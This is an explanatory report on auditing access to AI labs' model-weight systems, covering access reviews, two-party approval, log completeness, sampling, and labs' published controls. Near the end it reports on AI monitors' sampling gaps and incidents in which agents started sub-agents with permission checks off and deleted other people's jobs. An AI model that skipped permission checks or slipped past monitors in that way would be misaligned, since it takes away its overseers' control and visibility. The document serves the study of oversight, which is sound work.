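A manager with 300 accounts to review has an incentive to approve them all, because refusing one by mistake may stop a colleague's work that afternoon, while a mistaken approval usually has no visible effect. GitLab's ten-day deadline discourages managers from ignoring a review, since their staff lose access if they miss it, but a manager in a hurry can meet it by approving every account.

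GitLab's procedure gives no figures on how often reviewers refuse access. Ylonen's unused keys are indirect evidence that something had failed, but we can't tell from them whether reviewers approved old keys or companies never showed reviewers the keys.

A lab can test how often its reviewers approve access they should refuse. It could add ten accounts to a review that should all be refused, such as one for an engineer who changed teams in January, and count the refusals. If reviewers refuse six, a rough estimate is that they miss four in ten errors of that kind. The auditor can also check the times of the decisions, since three hundred approvals in two minutes would be little evidence that anyone considered them.

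Reviewers can refuse access more easily when they have better information. A reviewer who sees only Hanna's name and role has to guess whether she needs her access, but one who also sees that she last used it eight months ago has a reason to ask her.

### What happens between two reviews

If the lab reviews access on 2 January and again on 2 April, and a contractor has permission to log in only from 9 to 19 March, neither review will show the contractor's access.

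If a grant can start at any time, the chance that a quarterly review catches it is its length divided by 90 days. That is about 11% for the contractor's ten-day grant and about 0.05% for a one-hour grant. Monthly reviews would raise the chance for the ten-day grant to about a third, but would still miss almost every one-hour grant.

Reviewing more often is therefore a poor way to find short grants. The auditor can instead start with the list for 1 March and apply every recorded grant and removal. This gives thirteen people who had permission at some point in March, although the list has twelve names at the beginning and end of the month. The auditor should also compare the calculated list for 31 March with the real one. A difference means the history lacks a change, but if both a grant and its removal are missing, the two lists will agree and the auditor won't notice.

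When a review finds someone with access they shouldn't have, the lab needs to check whether they used it. GitLab calls this a *lookback*. The simplest version compares the account's last login with the date the access stopped being appropriate. If the login is later, staff examine what the account did. GitLab allows exceptions, for instance when someone kept supporting their old team during a transfer. A lookback happens only after a review finds the error, so nobody would carry one out for the contractor.

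### Temporary access and two-party approval

A lab can avoid much of this by giving nobody standing access to production. Engineers request access when they need it, and their access expires after a fixed period. With *two-party approval*, a second person must authorise each request. Anthropic says it uses two-party controls for access to its model weights.

Suppose the fictional lab replaces Hanna's eight-hour certificate with this system. On 9 March she requests two hours on `infer-07` and gives the number of a ticket about slow responses. A colleague approves, and the CA issues a certificate that only `infer-07` accepts and that expires at 16:00. Others have built similar systems. Ylonen describes STAR, an early system that set up access to shared accounts automatically once an administrator had approved it, and Netflix's BLESS, which issues short-lived SSH certificates on demand.

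The approval record contains Hanna's reason, the colleague's name, and the limits that the lab set before she connected, none of which appear in a login entry. Ylonen and colleagues recommend that a request also include the person responsible for the system, the place the connection will come from, and, for automated access, the command. They want the approvals kept in a protected database, because otherwise an auditor can't tell an approved key from an unapproved one.

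When access is temporary, managers still have to review who may request it (now the twelve engineers), who may approve requests, and who may change the approval rules. If Jonas can edit the rules, he can make himself an approver or remove the approval requirement.

Approval also does little to limit what someone does after logging in. Hanna's colleague approved work on a slow machine and won't see if she copies the weights instead. As root, she could also add her own key to an `authorized_keys` file and log in again the following week without asking anyone. A lab can prevent this by configuring its servers to ignore these files, as long as nobody with root changes the setting back.

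Approval can become routine. If three engineers on night duty approve one another's requests forty times a week, each knows that a refusal will delay a repair and annoy a colleague whose help they will soon need. The record then names a second person who barely considered the request. Occasional refusals, or questions before approval, are better evidence that the control works than a long run of approvals each given within seconds.

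Standing exceptions weaken the system further. The lab might automatically approve requests from on-call staff, exempt the deployment account, or let people renew access without a new approval. If Hanna keeps renewing her two-hour access all month, she effectively has standing access. Suppose the lab made 480 grants in March and its software approved 300 automatically. A second person approved only the other 180, or 37.5%, and the lab should report that figure alongside any claim that it uses two-party approval.

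An approval shows what the lab allowed, so the auditor has to match it to the sessions that took place. Hanna's login to `infer-07` at 14:02 fits her approval. A login to `infer-09` at 14:40 or a new login to `infer-07` at 17:15 would not fit, and would suggest an exception or another way in. If an approval has no matching session, she may have solved the problem without logging in, or her session may be missing from the log. The auditor should also check when sessions ended, since a session can outlast its certificate.

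### A dispute over permission at Twitter

In July 2022, Twitter's former head of security, Peiter Zatko, made a disclosure to US regulators that centred on the difference between the company's access rules and the access people actually had. CNN's *How Twitter's security affects your security* (2022) reports that Zatko alleged all engineers had some form of critical access to production and that Twitter did not log who went in or what they did. Twitter replied that engineering and product staff were authorised to enter production if they had "a specific business justification".

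The number of people with access at Twitter depends on the type of access counted. O'Sullivan, Duffy and Fung report Zatko's claim that roughly half the workforce had access to some critical controls (*Ex-Twitter exec blows the whistle, alleging reckless and negligent cybersecurity policies*). The Office of Senator Josh Hawley summarises Zatko's testimony that more than 4,000 engineers had access to user data (*Twitter Whistleblower*, 2022).

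Twitter also said it blocked laptops with outdated software from production and required review and record-keeping before staff changed the live product. It called the disclosure a "false narrative" and said it had fired Zatko in January 2022 for poor performance. Zatko, who believed the dismissal was retaliation, could receive a share of any penalties. Both sides therefore had reasons to present the facts selectively.

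Their statements about permission could both be true. Twitter could have required a business justification for access and still authorised every engineer, if working as an engineer counted as one. Zatko (2022) told senators in written answers, *Questions for the Record*, that engineers received basic production access when they joined, and that they worked on the live service because Twitter lacked a proper test environment. That would have given almost all of them a reason for access. An auditor could test the company's reply by asking for the justification recorded for each account. If four thousand entries read "engineer", the rule restricted hardly anyone.

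Zatko's claim about logging was less absolute in his written answers. He described "insufficient logging (and/or insufficient monitoring of logs)" and acknowledged that Twitter could sometimes tell who had accessed data. The difference between insufficient logging and insufficient monitoring matters because an auditor can still examine logs that nobody has read. Twitter's reply about business justifications doesn't address that difference.

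In January 2023 a second whistleblower made a related allegation. *Musk's Twitter still has a 'GodMode' that allows any engineer to tweet* (Hearing, 2023) describes an internal setting that let engineers post from any account, although Twitter had said in 2020 that it had restricted such functions. An engineer could reportedly turn it on by changing one line of code from "FALSE" to "TRUE". According to 9to5Mac, the complaint says the engineer then ran the code from a production machine reachable over SSH, and that security staff couldn't tell who had done so. If so, a list of staff with permission to post for others would have been almost meaningless, because anyone who could log in to production could give themselves that permission.

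Zatko also alleged that when the Federal Trade Commission asked about a weakness, Twitter would describe one place where it had fixed the problem, as though the fix were typical. He proposed that regulators demand verifiable data representative of the whole company. An auditor who receives a list of twelve names from one cluster should likewise ask for the lists from all the others.

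## When can an auditor conclude that nobody else got in?

If a lab claims that only twelve approved engineers got into its inference machines, one authentic log entry showing a login by a thirteenth person disproves the claim. Proving it is much harder, because even ten thousand entries naming approved engineers don't rule out another login that left no entry. The auditor also needs evidence that a login by anyone else would have appeared in the log.

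### Three verdicts

Zhao turns this asymmetry into a rule for any claim that every action of some kind met a stated policy. The rule has three possible verdicts:

- *Contradicted*: the records establish that an authenticated action within the claim's scope broke the policy.
- *Supported*: there is evidence that the records captured every action within the scope, and each one met the policy.
- *Undecidable*: neither of these is true. The auditor then has to name the missing record.

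Sometimes the violation is the absence of something, such as an approval. The auditor can then call the claim contradicted only if the approval records are complete, because otherwise the approval might be in records the lab lost.

*Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?* (2026), a paper on diagnosing faults in groups of AI agents, applies a similar rule to all the possible runs that fit the records. A violation is established if all of those runs include it, ruled out if none does, and unknown if only some do. More records can only reduce the number of possible runs, so they can settle an unknown verdict but can't reverse a settled one unless a record was wrong.

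An inconclusive audit leaves a lab's claim unproven, though it is easy to mistake for a pass. *Operational Identity* (2026), which proposes audits of how software decides that two things are the same, treats an indeterminate result as equivalent to no examination. It adds that privacy, security and trade secrets often prevent auditors from reaching a verdict. AI labs have good reasons to keep their security logs confidential, but a lab that withholds its gateway log still hasn't shown that its claim is true.

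### Why a signed log can't prove the claim

Zhao proves that signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints on a lab's own log can't establish that the log is complete. The proof compares two possible versions of March. In one, the 497 logins in the log are the only ones that happened. In the other, a thirteenth person also logged in, but the server didn't record it.

The auditor receives the same log in both cases, with the same signatures and codes, because the server calculated them from the entries it made. Any rule that uses only this log must therefore return the same verdict in both cases. "Supported" would be wrong in the second case and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so a rule that is never wrong must return "undecidable".

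The same argument applies to independent records if the extra login could have happened without changing them. A gateway log, for example, helps only with logins that have to pass through the gateway.

The proof assumes that the audited party may leave out actions but never invents them. Zhao also assumes that the independent writer accurately records everything that passes through it, that the audited party can't alter those records, and that an approval from a signed-in account came from the account's owner.

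These assumptions can fail at the fictional lab. Someone with root could add a false entry to frame a colleague, so the auditor should check an incriminating server entry against the gateway and the certificate authority before calling the claim contradicted. A gateway run by a separate security team is independent of the twelve engineers, but not of an executive who wants to hide an embarrassing login. A customer worried about such an executive would need records from outside the company, such as the cloud provider's.

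Zhao's standard is also stricter than that of ordinary auditing, because a sound rule must never be wrong, while financial auditors accept some uncertainty. Zhao says these verdicts aren't professional assurance opinions.

### Testing the lab's claim

The lab's narrower claim already specifies a policy, a period and a type of event. Before anyone opens a log, the lab and the auditor also have to agree on which records to use and which decision rule to apply.

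| Element | What they agree |
|---|---|
| Policy | Only engineers on version 3 of the approved list may log in over SSH, each from a personal account. The deployment service account is exempt. |
| Machines | Every VM that held production weights at any time in the period |
| Period | 00:00 UTC on 1 March to 00:00 UTC on 1 April 2026 |
| Login records | SSH logs, which the machines write, and the connection log of the gateway, which a separate security team runs |
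| Other records | VM inventory and firewall history from the control plane log, and the approved list with its change history from the compliance team |
| Contradicted if | An authentic record shows a successful login from an account the policy doesn't permit |
| Supported if | Every login had to pass through the gateway, the gateway's log has no gaps, and each connection matches either a permitted login or a refused attempt |
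| Undecidable if | Neither condition holds |

The auditor first receives the permission list and the firewall settings for 31 March. Whether anyone else got in is undecidable from these, because settings don't show who logged in. The lab then supplies the SSH logs, which contain 497 logins from permitted accounts and have a valid hash chain. Zhao's proof shows that the question is still undecidable.

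The gateway's log arrives next and lists 500 connections, of which 497 match the SSH logs. The other three went to `infer-19` on the afternoon of 12 March, when its disk was full and it couldn't save login entries. Two came from Hanna's account and the third from `mruiz`, the account of the contractor who had permission to log in from 9 to 19 March but wasn't on the approved list.

The gateway records only that a connection opened. The server's reply accepting or refusing the login is encrypted, so the contractor may have tried to log in and failed. The auditor still can't reach a verdict without a record of whether that login succeeded.

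The kernel on `infer-19` sends its events to a central server, where the auditor finds a session that opened under the contractor's account one second after the gateway's entry. The compliance team's complete change history shows that nobody added the contractor to the list. Together, these records contradict the claim that nobody else got in, regardless of the other 499 connections and even if there were a gap elsewhere in the logs.

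If the kernel had recorded a refused login instead, the auditor still couldn't call the claim supported yet. The firewall history would also have to show that the machines accepted SSH connections only from the gateway throughout March, and the gateway's heartbeats would have to show that it never stopped recording. Logins from a machine to itself, such as `ssh root@localhost`, never reach the gateway, so the lab would have to exclude them from the claim or provide another complete record of them.

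Even then, an auditor could not determine whether only the twelve approved engineers reached the inference machines, as the lab originally claimed, because that claim also covers routes that bypass SSH and is about people rather than accounts.

A lab that loses a log can avoid being found in violation. In one of Zhao's examples, a server's log for the relevant hour disappears in a storage migration, and no surviving record contains the required approval. Zhao says reporting a violation would be an error because the approval may have existed. The auditor should instead report the lost log as a separate failure.

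### Matching two records

The auditor *reconciles* the SSH logs with the gateway's log by matching each entry in one record to at most one entry in the other. The auditor then investigates every unmatched entry in either record.

An entry that appears only in the gateway's log may be a refused login or a login whose server entry was lost or deleted. An entry that appears only on the server may be a login that bypassed the gateway, a connection the gateway failed to record, or a forgery. The auditor needs further evidence to tell these apart, but a short list of unmatched entries is much easier to investigate than two whole logs.

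How well the auditor can match the two logs depends on the fields they share. If the auditor matches by account and time and allows five minutes' difference, a login missing from one log could be matched to that log's entry for another login by the same person. If the auditor allows only one second, a slow clock will leave many properly logged logins unmatched. Matching by port number works better. The server's entry for Hanna's login shows that the connection came from port 51820 on the gateway. If the gateway also records the port it used for each outgoing connection, the auditor can match the two entries almost exactly.

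Auditors don't always have an independent record. Dai and colleagues examined sixteen frameworks for running AI agents, and none kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Auditors of SSH access are better placed because gateways and control planes often write separate records already.

### Making access depend on the record

A lab can also design the gateway so that nobody gets through without leaving an entry. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) calls this completeness *by construction*, which means that no action can take effect until the system has saved its entry. Telling an AI agent to log its own actions doesn't qualify, because a faulty or compromised agent could act without logging it.

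Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested a service that decides whether an AI agent may use a tool, saves the decision in a database, and only then answers the agent. If it can't save the decision, it returns an error. Shaw ran it 70 times with 13 kinds of fault, including crashes, network failures and full disks. Across 155,946 requests, every decision that reached a client was in the log exactly once.

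To confirm that the test could detect losses, Shaw deliberately made the database report each entry as saved before it had reached the disk. The system then lost seven decisions in crashes over five runs, at least one in each run, and the hash chains still verified every time.

The log also contained 287 decisions that the client never received and 4,548 that it received too late. A gateway that worked this way could record permission for a login that then failed, so its log would list everyone who might have got in, including some who didn't.

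Saving the entries took about 45% of the service's time per decision, and on a laptop the service could handle a median of 58.5 decisions a second for one customer. A lab with 500 logins a month wouldn't notice that delay. The greater drawback, as with Kubernetes' strict mode, is that a logging fault can lock engineers out. By default, Shaw's system instead lets the action go ahead, and the client saves a note that a decision is missing, so an auditor should check which setting a lab used. Shaw didn't test power cuts, and the guarantee covers only requests that go through the service.

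### What a random sample can show

Auditors often examine a random sample of sessions. Suppose a share *p* of all sessions is improper. The chance that one randomly chosen session is proper is 1 − *p*, so the chance that *n* of them are all proper is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate of improper sessions that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

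This is the 95% upper bound. If the true rate were any higher, a clean sample would happen less than 5% of the time. The last column below applies the bound to a lab with 10,000 sessions a year.

| Sessions sampled, all proper | Upper bound on the improper share | Improper sessions that could remain |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% | About 1,130 |
| 59 | 4.95% | About 495 |
| 300 | 0.99% | About 99 |

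Accounting standards use similar numbers. The US Government Accountability Office's *Financial Audit Manual* (GAO (2026)) treats 45 items with no exceptions as enough for 90% confidence that the exception rate is at most 5%, and 58 as enough for 95% confidence. PCAOB's *AS 2315* gives an example with 60 items.

A 5% limit may be reasonable when the exceptions are invoices without a manager's initials. It is far too high for access to model weights, because someone could steal the weights in a single improper session. If exactly one of the 10,000 sessions is improper, a sample of 25 has a 0.25% chance of including it. The auditor would need to examine 9,500 sessions to have a 95% chance.

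Software can compare all 10,000 account names with the approved list in seconds, so an auditor has no reason to sample for that test. Sampling is more useful for questions that need human judgement, such as whether the ticket for a session justified root access. If the tickets for all 59 sampled sessions did, that would be fair evidence that the approval process usually works.

An auditor who samples sessions from the log can't find sessions that the log omits. GAO requires auditors to test whether the list they sample from is complete.

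If an auditor samples a session and the lab can't find the approval for it, the GAO and PCAOB standards would both normally treat the missing record as an exception, which counts against the lab. Zhao's rule would instead give a verdict of undecidable. The results differ because the sample measures how reliably the lab follows its procedure, including keeping records, while Zhao's rule is for deciding whether a particular violation happened.

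### Planted test logins

An auditor can estimate how many logins a log misses by making test logins and checking whether they appear. Suppose a tester logs in to 40 randomly chosen machines at random times in March, without warning the people who run the logs, and the auditor keeps a sealed list of the tests. If only 36 of them appear in the central log, the log is missing roughly 10% of logins.

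If all 40 test logins appear in the log, the sampling formula gives an upper bound of 7.2% on the share of logins it misses. With 497 real logins in the log, up to about 39 more could be missing. Getting the bound below 1% takes 299 test logins with no misses, which is practical only if software makes them.

Finding a route that is never logged takes far fewer tests. One session through the serial console will show whether console sessions appear in the central log, so the auditor should try every route at least once before repeating any. The tests also have to cover every type of machine, including new clusters and VMs that exist for only an hour.

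Having testers log in normally only measures how many log records are lost by accident. To learn what happens when someone tries to hide, the lab could give a tester root on one machine, ask them to connect again without leaving a record, and check which logs still show the connection. The claim that nobody but the twelve got in needs an exception for all these tests, since a tester outside that group would otherwise make it false.

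Planted cases can test the auditor as well. Zhao suggests creating a set of records with known violations, deleting some entries or a whole log, and signing what remains. Researchers could then count how often auditors reach the correct verdict, including when that verdict is "undecidable". Zhao hasn't yet run this test.

### Estimating what both logs missed

When two logs are incomplete, an auditor can use their overlap to estimate how many sessions neither recorded. Ecologists developed this method, called *capture-recapture*, to count animals. Suppose that in April the lab's machines log 940 SSH sessions, a separate network log has 900, and 860 appear in both.

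| | In the network log | Not in the network log |
|---|---|---|
| In the machines' logs | 860 | 80 |
| Not in the machines' logs | 40 | Unknown |

Together the logs contain 980 different sessions. The machines recorded 860 of the 900 sessions in the network log, or about 95.6%. If they recorded the same share of all sessions, then 940 is 95.6% of the total, and the total is about 984:

940 × 900 / 860 ≈ 984

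About four sessions are therefore in neither log. The same answer comes from 80 × 40 / 860 ≈ 3.7. *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* used a slightly adjusted formula to combine two medical databases. For the lab's figures, that formula also gives 984 sessions, with a margin of error of about four.

The hepatitis study lists four assumptions: the population is clearly defined, the matching is reliable, the two sources are independent, and every case has the same chance of appearing in a given source. The last two are doubtful for access logs. Someone trying to stay out of the machines' logs will probably try to stay out of the network log too.

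The estimate is too low when both logs miss the same sessions. Suppose Jonas also opened 50 sessions through the serial console in April and neither log recorded them. The three known numbers in the table would stay the same, so the formula would still give 984, although the true total would be about 1,034. If the two logs matched perfectly, the formula would always give an estimate of zero missing sessions, however many both logs had missed.

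Even a weaker connection between the logs can change the answer greatly. If the odds of appearing in the network log are ten times higher for sessions in the machines' logs than for other sessions, the estimate of missing sessions rises from 4 to 37, and both estimates fit the same three numbers equally well. Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, show that models that fit the observed data identically can give arbitrarily different totals, so the choice between them depends on an assumption that the data can't test. If nobody can justify such an assumption, they advise against giving an estimate.

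A third source can help show whether two others depend on each other. A review of French medical databases, *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, recommends using at least three for this reason. Doctors who enter diagnoses in hospital records are often also responsible for reporting them elsewhere, so a case missing from one source is more likely to be missing from the other. Two logs that the same engineers maintain could have the same problem.

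Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested the method on AI agents by replaying their recorded actions while repeatedly stopping the programs that carried two of the logs. A third record came from the final state of the systems the agents had changed. With all three records, the 95% interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs (97%). Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs because of faults, and counting those as failures lowers the success rate to 90%. With only the two logs, the interval contained the true number in 10 of the 277 runs. Both logs had lost entries in the same outages, so their overlap made them look more complete than they were.

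In simulations, Theodoro found several ways the estimate could fail without any warning in the result. When the logs lost 20% more of the actions that the third record couldn't show, the interval contained the true number in only 19% of trials and was hardly any wider than before. Matching errors had a similar effect. In one set of trials, the success rate was 95% when each action had an exact identifier and 40% when Theodoro matched records by what the action did.

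If one system sees every session, numbering them is better than estimating, because an auditor can find missing sessions from gaps in the numbers. But sessions that bypass the system leave no gap. When 5% of actions bypassed it in Theodoro's simulations, an estimate based on the numbers almost always failed, while the three-record estimate succeeded in 93% of trials.

The estimate is useful mainly as a warning about the lab's claim. If it suggests that four sessions are missing, the auditor can't call the claim supported, and an estimate of zero isn't enough to support it either. The 40 sessions that appear only in the network log are more useful, because the auditor can investigate each of them.

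### Searching a large log for rare misuse

Software can reliably find an account that isn't on a list. Sessions in which someone used Hanna's stolen credential, or Hanna herself copied the weights, are much harder to find because the account name is correct. Labs can use automated detectors to look for unusual behaviour, but misuse is so rare that most alarms will probably be false.

Suppose two of the lab's 10,000 sessions in a year involve misuse, and a detector flags 90% of such sessions and 1% of the others. On average, it would produce 1.8 correct alarms (90% of 2) and about 100 false ones (1% of 9,998). Fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct, even though the detector sounds accurate.

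Improving the detection rate hardly helps. Even if a detector flagged all misuse, only about 2% of its alarms would be correct. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise that share to about 15%.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) considers a small office whose computers produce a million audit records a day, including 20 from two intrusions. If a detector flags all 20 and wrongly flags one in 100,000 of the other records, about two-thirds of its alarms are real. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, only about 2% are real. Axelsson thought staff would soon learn to ignore such a system, and cited studies of power stations and factories suggesting that most operators stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

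False alarms are still a problem. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector for malicious commands. Such commands were so rare that the detector produced far more false alarms than its developers expected. They preferred to have analysts check the extra alarms, since a stricter detector might miss real attacks. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) recommends studying false alarms as closely as correct ones. At the fictional lab, such a study might show that half the false alarms come from one backup script, which engineers could then change.

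The amount of work depends on what the detector examines. A hundred false alarms a year is about two a week, so one person could investigate them all. At the same 1% rate, a detector that examined a million file operations a day would raise 10,000 false alarms every day. Judging each session as a whole, or watching only a few important files such as the weights, is therefore more practical.

AI models can read far more session recordings than people can, but their conclusions need checking. Dai and colleagues asked three models to examine agents' records and say which of their evidence came from something other than the agent's own words. The models overstated the share that did by 18 to 55 percentage points. A model reviewing Hanna's session might treat a comment she typed, such as "routine backup", as confirmation that the copying was routine. The reviewer should look for the backup request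 in the ticket system instead.

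## What have AI labs disclosed about these controls and their failures?

AI labs publish descriptions of their access controls, and in 2026 Anthropic also began publishing detailed accounts of failures. A customer can learn from these documents that a lab requires a second person's approval before anyone accesses model weights, but can rarely learn how many people had that access in a given month or who used it.

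Most of the incidents below come from Anthropic. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) notes that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards, so the number of incidents is poor evidence that Anthropic's controls fail more often than other labs'.

Nearly all of these incidents involve logs of what people asked the models and what the models did, not SSH logs. None shows that an unapproved engineer logged in to an inference machine. They still matter to an access audit because AI transcripts and login entries can go missing for the same reasons.

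### Anthropic's controls

In May 2025, Anthropic described its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which included more than 100 new security controls. Employees who need access to model weights have to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and their permission expires automatically. The company also collects security events in a central log, searches them automatically for suspicious activity, and sets up decoys to attract intruders.

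Another control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If the weights take up two terabytes and the limit is 100 megabits per second, copying them out would take about 44 hours, which gives the lab time to notice. This could help against an approved engineer like Hanna, whose login would look normal. Anthropic called its 2025 limits preliminary.

The same document lists unfinished work, including "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls", but does not give the number of exceptions. An auditor would want that number first, because a single exempt account would make the claim that "every access needs two people" false.

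Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists ten notable controls. One requires privileged cloud identities to sign in again every hour, so a stolen session soon stops working. Another rejects operations on sensitive resources unless they come from approved network locations. The hourly rule covers cloud identities, so at the fictional lab it would limit Jonas's control plane role but not necessarily Hanna's SSH sessions.

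The February report still left "sophisticated insiders" outside the scope of ASL-3. Anthropic defines them by their access to systems that process weights, not by their skill, so all twelve of the fictional lab's approved engineers would qualify. Two-party approval and central logging still apply to these insiders, but Anthropic doesn't claim that its defences would stop them.

In a post on 31 August 2026, Anthropic reported that it had reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems containing weights or customer data. It also reported expanding monitoring of its host machines, setting its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, and temporarily moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. The post doesn't give the number of accounts with standing access before or after the change, so readers can't tell from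 it how large the reduction was.

Central logging is also less complete than the 2025 description might suggest. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of safety goals, sets 1 January 2027 as the target for comprehensive central records of all critical AI development. AI models would search these records for worrying behaviour by people and other AI systems. The two documents are consistent, since a central log of security events can omit much of what researchers and agents do.

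The roadmap's October 2026 update added goals for the physical security of data centres, because Anthropic is building more of its own and running more software directly on physical servers. A lab that does this takes over access routes its cloud provider used to control, such as the servers' management controllers. The update also describes a prototype that checks whether a model's outputs come from a specific set of weights, which could help reveal an administrator who had replaced the model users were meant to get.

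### What Anthropic leaves out

Anthropic redacts some text from its public reports and usually marks the redactions. In a February 2026 footnote to the entry on two-party approval, the company said it had redacted content for public safety. In April, it published almost the same list of controls but cited intellectual property in the footnote to that entry. Readers can't tell whether the missing text describes an exemption, a weakness or just the design of the system.

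Anthropic also redacted caveats on six of the ten controls listed in its 186-page August 2026 Risk Report without identifying the six, according to a security blogger's summary (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). A customer who relies on one of the ten therefore can't tell whether it has a caveat.

Labs have good reasons to keep some of this secret. Attackers could use a public list of exempt accounts to choose targets, and Anthropic cites this kind of risk as a reason for redacting its roadmap. It shares the full roadmap with its board, all its full-time employees and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. The employees whose access an auditor would examine can therefore read more about the company's protections than its customers can.

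Anthropic also had one of its own models review part of the August report. According to The Next Web, the model had access to internal messages, documents and code, and finished in 24 minutes. Its review described the section as candid and largely faithful, but criticized Anthropic for fully redacting an incident it rated among the most informative about alignment, arguing that the company could have published an abstracted version. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them. This is some evidence that the company didn't filter the review heavily, although a model assessing its own developer is not an independent auditor.

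### What other labs say

OpenAI published an account of its research security in June 2024. It describes an internal service, AccessManager, which sends each access request to the approvers that a policy specifies and can grant access for a limited time. More than one person must approve access to the storage that holds research model weights. This system is similar to Anthropic's.

Google's most relevant statement is about its infrastructure in general. In 2019, its engineers described a policy called Zero Touch Production, which requires every change to production to be made by automation, checked by software first, or made through an emergency route that leaves an audit record. If Google applies the policy fully to the machines that run its Gemini models, a log of engineers' SSH logins would cover only a small part of the relevant access, and an auditor would also need the automation's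 records.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommends stronger security as models become more capable. The first version, from May 2024, included a level at which nobody outside the core research team could access weights on their own, with exceptions for business need. Later versions refer to RAND's security levels instead. The framework recommends these levels for models that reach certain capabilities, so it doesn't show which controls the company had in place on a given date.

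Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 would similarly limit access to a high-risk model to a core research team, and access to a critical-risk model to a small number of experts. Meta has published the weights of many of its models, so those weights don't need protection from theft. But administrators of the machines that serve those models could still read users' conversations or alter the models' answers.

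In its 2025 risk management framework, xAI set the goal of security sufficient to prevent a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical information about its models. This goal is harder to audit than OpenAI's rule, because an auditor can count the access grants that lack a second approval but can't use a similar list to establish that security is sufficient.

### Do cloud providers' staff count?

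Anthropic offers its models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In 2025, critics argued that this probably put it in breach of its own security standard. Under that standard, ASL-3, Anthropic promises strong protection against most attackers, including corporate espionage teams. The critics pointed out that cloud companies run the machines that hold the weights, that some of these companies compete with Anthropic, and that their executives could direct staff with physical access to the hardware. If Anthropic couldn't stop such a team, they argued, it wasn't meeting the standard.

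Anthropic replied that it applied ASL-3 protections in all its deployment environments, including cloud ones, and had made no exceptions, but that it couldn't discuss particular partnerships. One employee's personal impression was that the standard did cover partners' staff who have physical access to machines but no authorised access to weights, and that the company was highly protected against them. The employee added that the decision wasn't theirs and that they didn't know all the details of how the company had checked its partners' controls.

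Much of the disagreement is about what counts as access. Under the 2025 standard, a "basic" insider has neither persistent nor temporary access to systems that process weights. A technician who can open a server arguably has access to that system, which would put them outside the standard's scope. If access means an account with permission to read the weights, the technician is within scope. An executive who orders the theft is even harder to classify, because they could be the head of a corporate espionage team or an insider at a trusted partner.

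Anthropic also says in its reply that partners must have equivalent controls, including audit logs, protection against insiders and approval of access to model deployments. This doesn't quite address the critics' objection, because they doubted that any such requirement would stop a provider that wanted to break it. Better evidence would be the provider's host logs, its data centre entry records, and attestation from hardware that the provider's staff can't easily tamper with. The employee added that Anthropic would treat a theft as a security incident even if the thief was outside the standard's scope, so less depends on resolving this dispute.

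### How much agent activity does anyone examine?

AI agents now do much of the work that engineers used to do by hand, sometimes with access to sensitive systems. Anthropic uses other AI models to review what these agents did, mostly afterward. In February 2026, one such monitor covered at least 10% of the code edits and commands that the company's coding agent made for more than 90% of employees. A fairly small minority had opted out, including some who were using the agent with user data that needed more privacy than the monitor could provide. The monitor therefore missed some of the work where misuse could do the most harm.

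By August there were two monitors, one that examines only what the agent writes and another that also examines what it was asked. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) quotes the rates at which they sample the activity of most internal users.

| Activity | What the monitor examines | Share covered |
|---|---|---|
| Extended thinking in the most common agent programs | Output only | All |
| Other extended thinking with signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
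| Possibly impactful actions in common coding agents | Request and output | 25% |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | Request and output | 0.2% |
| All traffic | Request and output | A further 0.02%, not consistently |

The sampling rates matter less for long sessions than for short ones. If the monitor picks each step independently at a rate of 0.2%, it has about a 2% chance of examining at least one step in a ten-step task and about a 50% chance in a 350-step task. Researchers read about 50 cases a week after software filters out likely false alarms.

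Anthropic acknowledges that the system misses some agent activity and that there are simple ways to disable it, which it describes only in the unredacted report. When Anthropic asked its models to guess the most important weaknesses without telling them any, the models did not name them. This is mildly reassuring about the models, but it doesn't protect against an employee who has read the full report.

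### The agent that deleted other people's jobs

The August report describes an employee whose AI use Anthropic neither logged nor monitored. According to ai.rud.is, the employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Following old instructions, the agent started more agents with their permission checks turned off, and Anthropic didn't monitor these agents either. One of them deleted a large number of programs that people had scheduled to run on the cluster.

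Anthropic discovered the deletion because the jobs were missing. It believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and deleted the others by mistake, but it can't confirm this without a record of the agent's reasoning and actions. If the agent had copied a file instead, nothing would have been missing, and the company might not have known to investigate.

The company has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping permission checks. But thezvi quotes the company's admission that monitoring "still doesn't cover all employees and all usage" on very sensitive clusters. At other labs too, the people exempt from logging may have access to the most valuable systems. An auditor of human access should check for this by comparing the list of logging exemptions with the list of privileged accounts.

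In April, Anthropic described two incidents in which the model Claude Mythos Preview inadvertently deleted large numbers of cluster jobs. The first stage of monitoring flagged both incidents. The second stage, which determines what researchers see, forwarded neither, probably because it was focused on more catastrophic risks. An access auditor should therefore count an alert as a working control only if they can find out who received it and what that person did next.

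### A setting that turned off its own log

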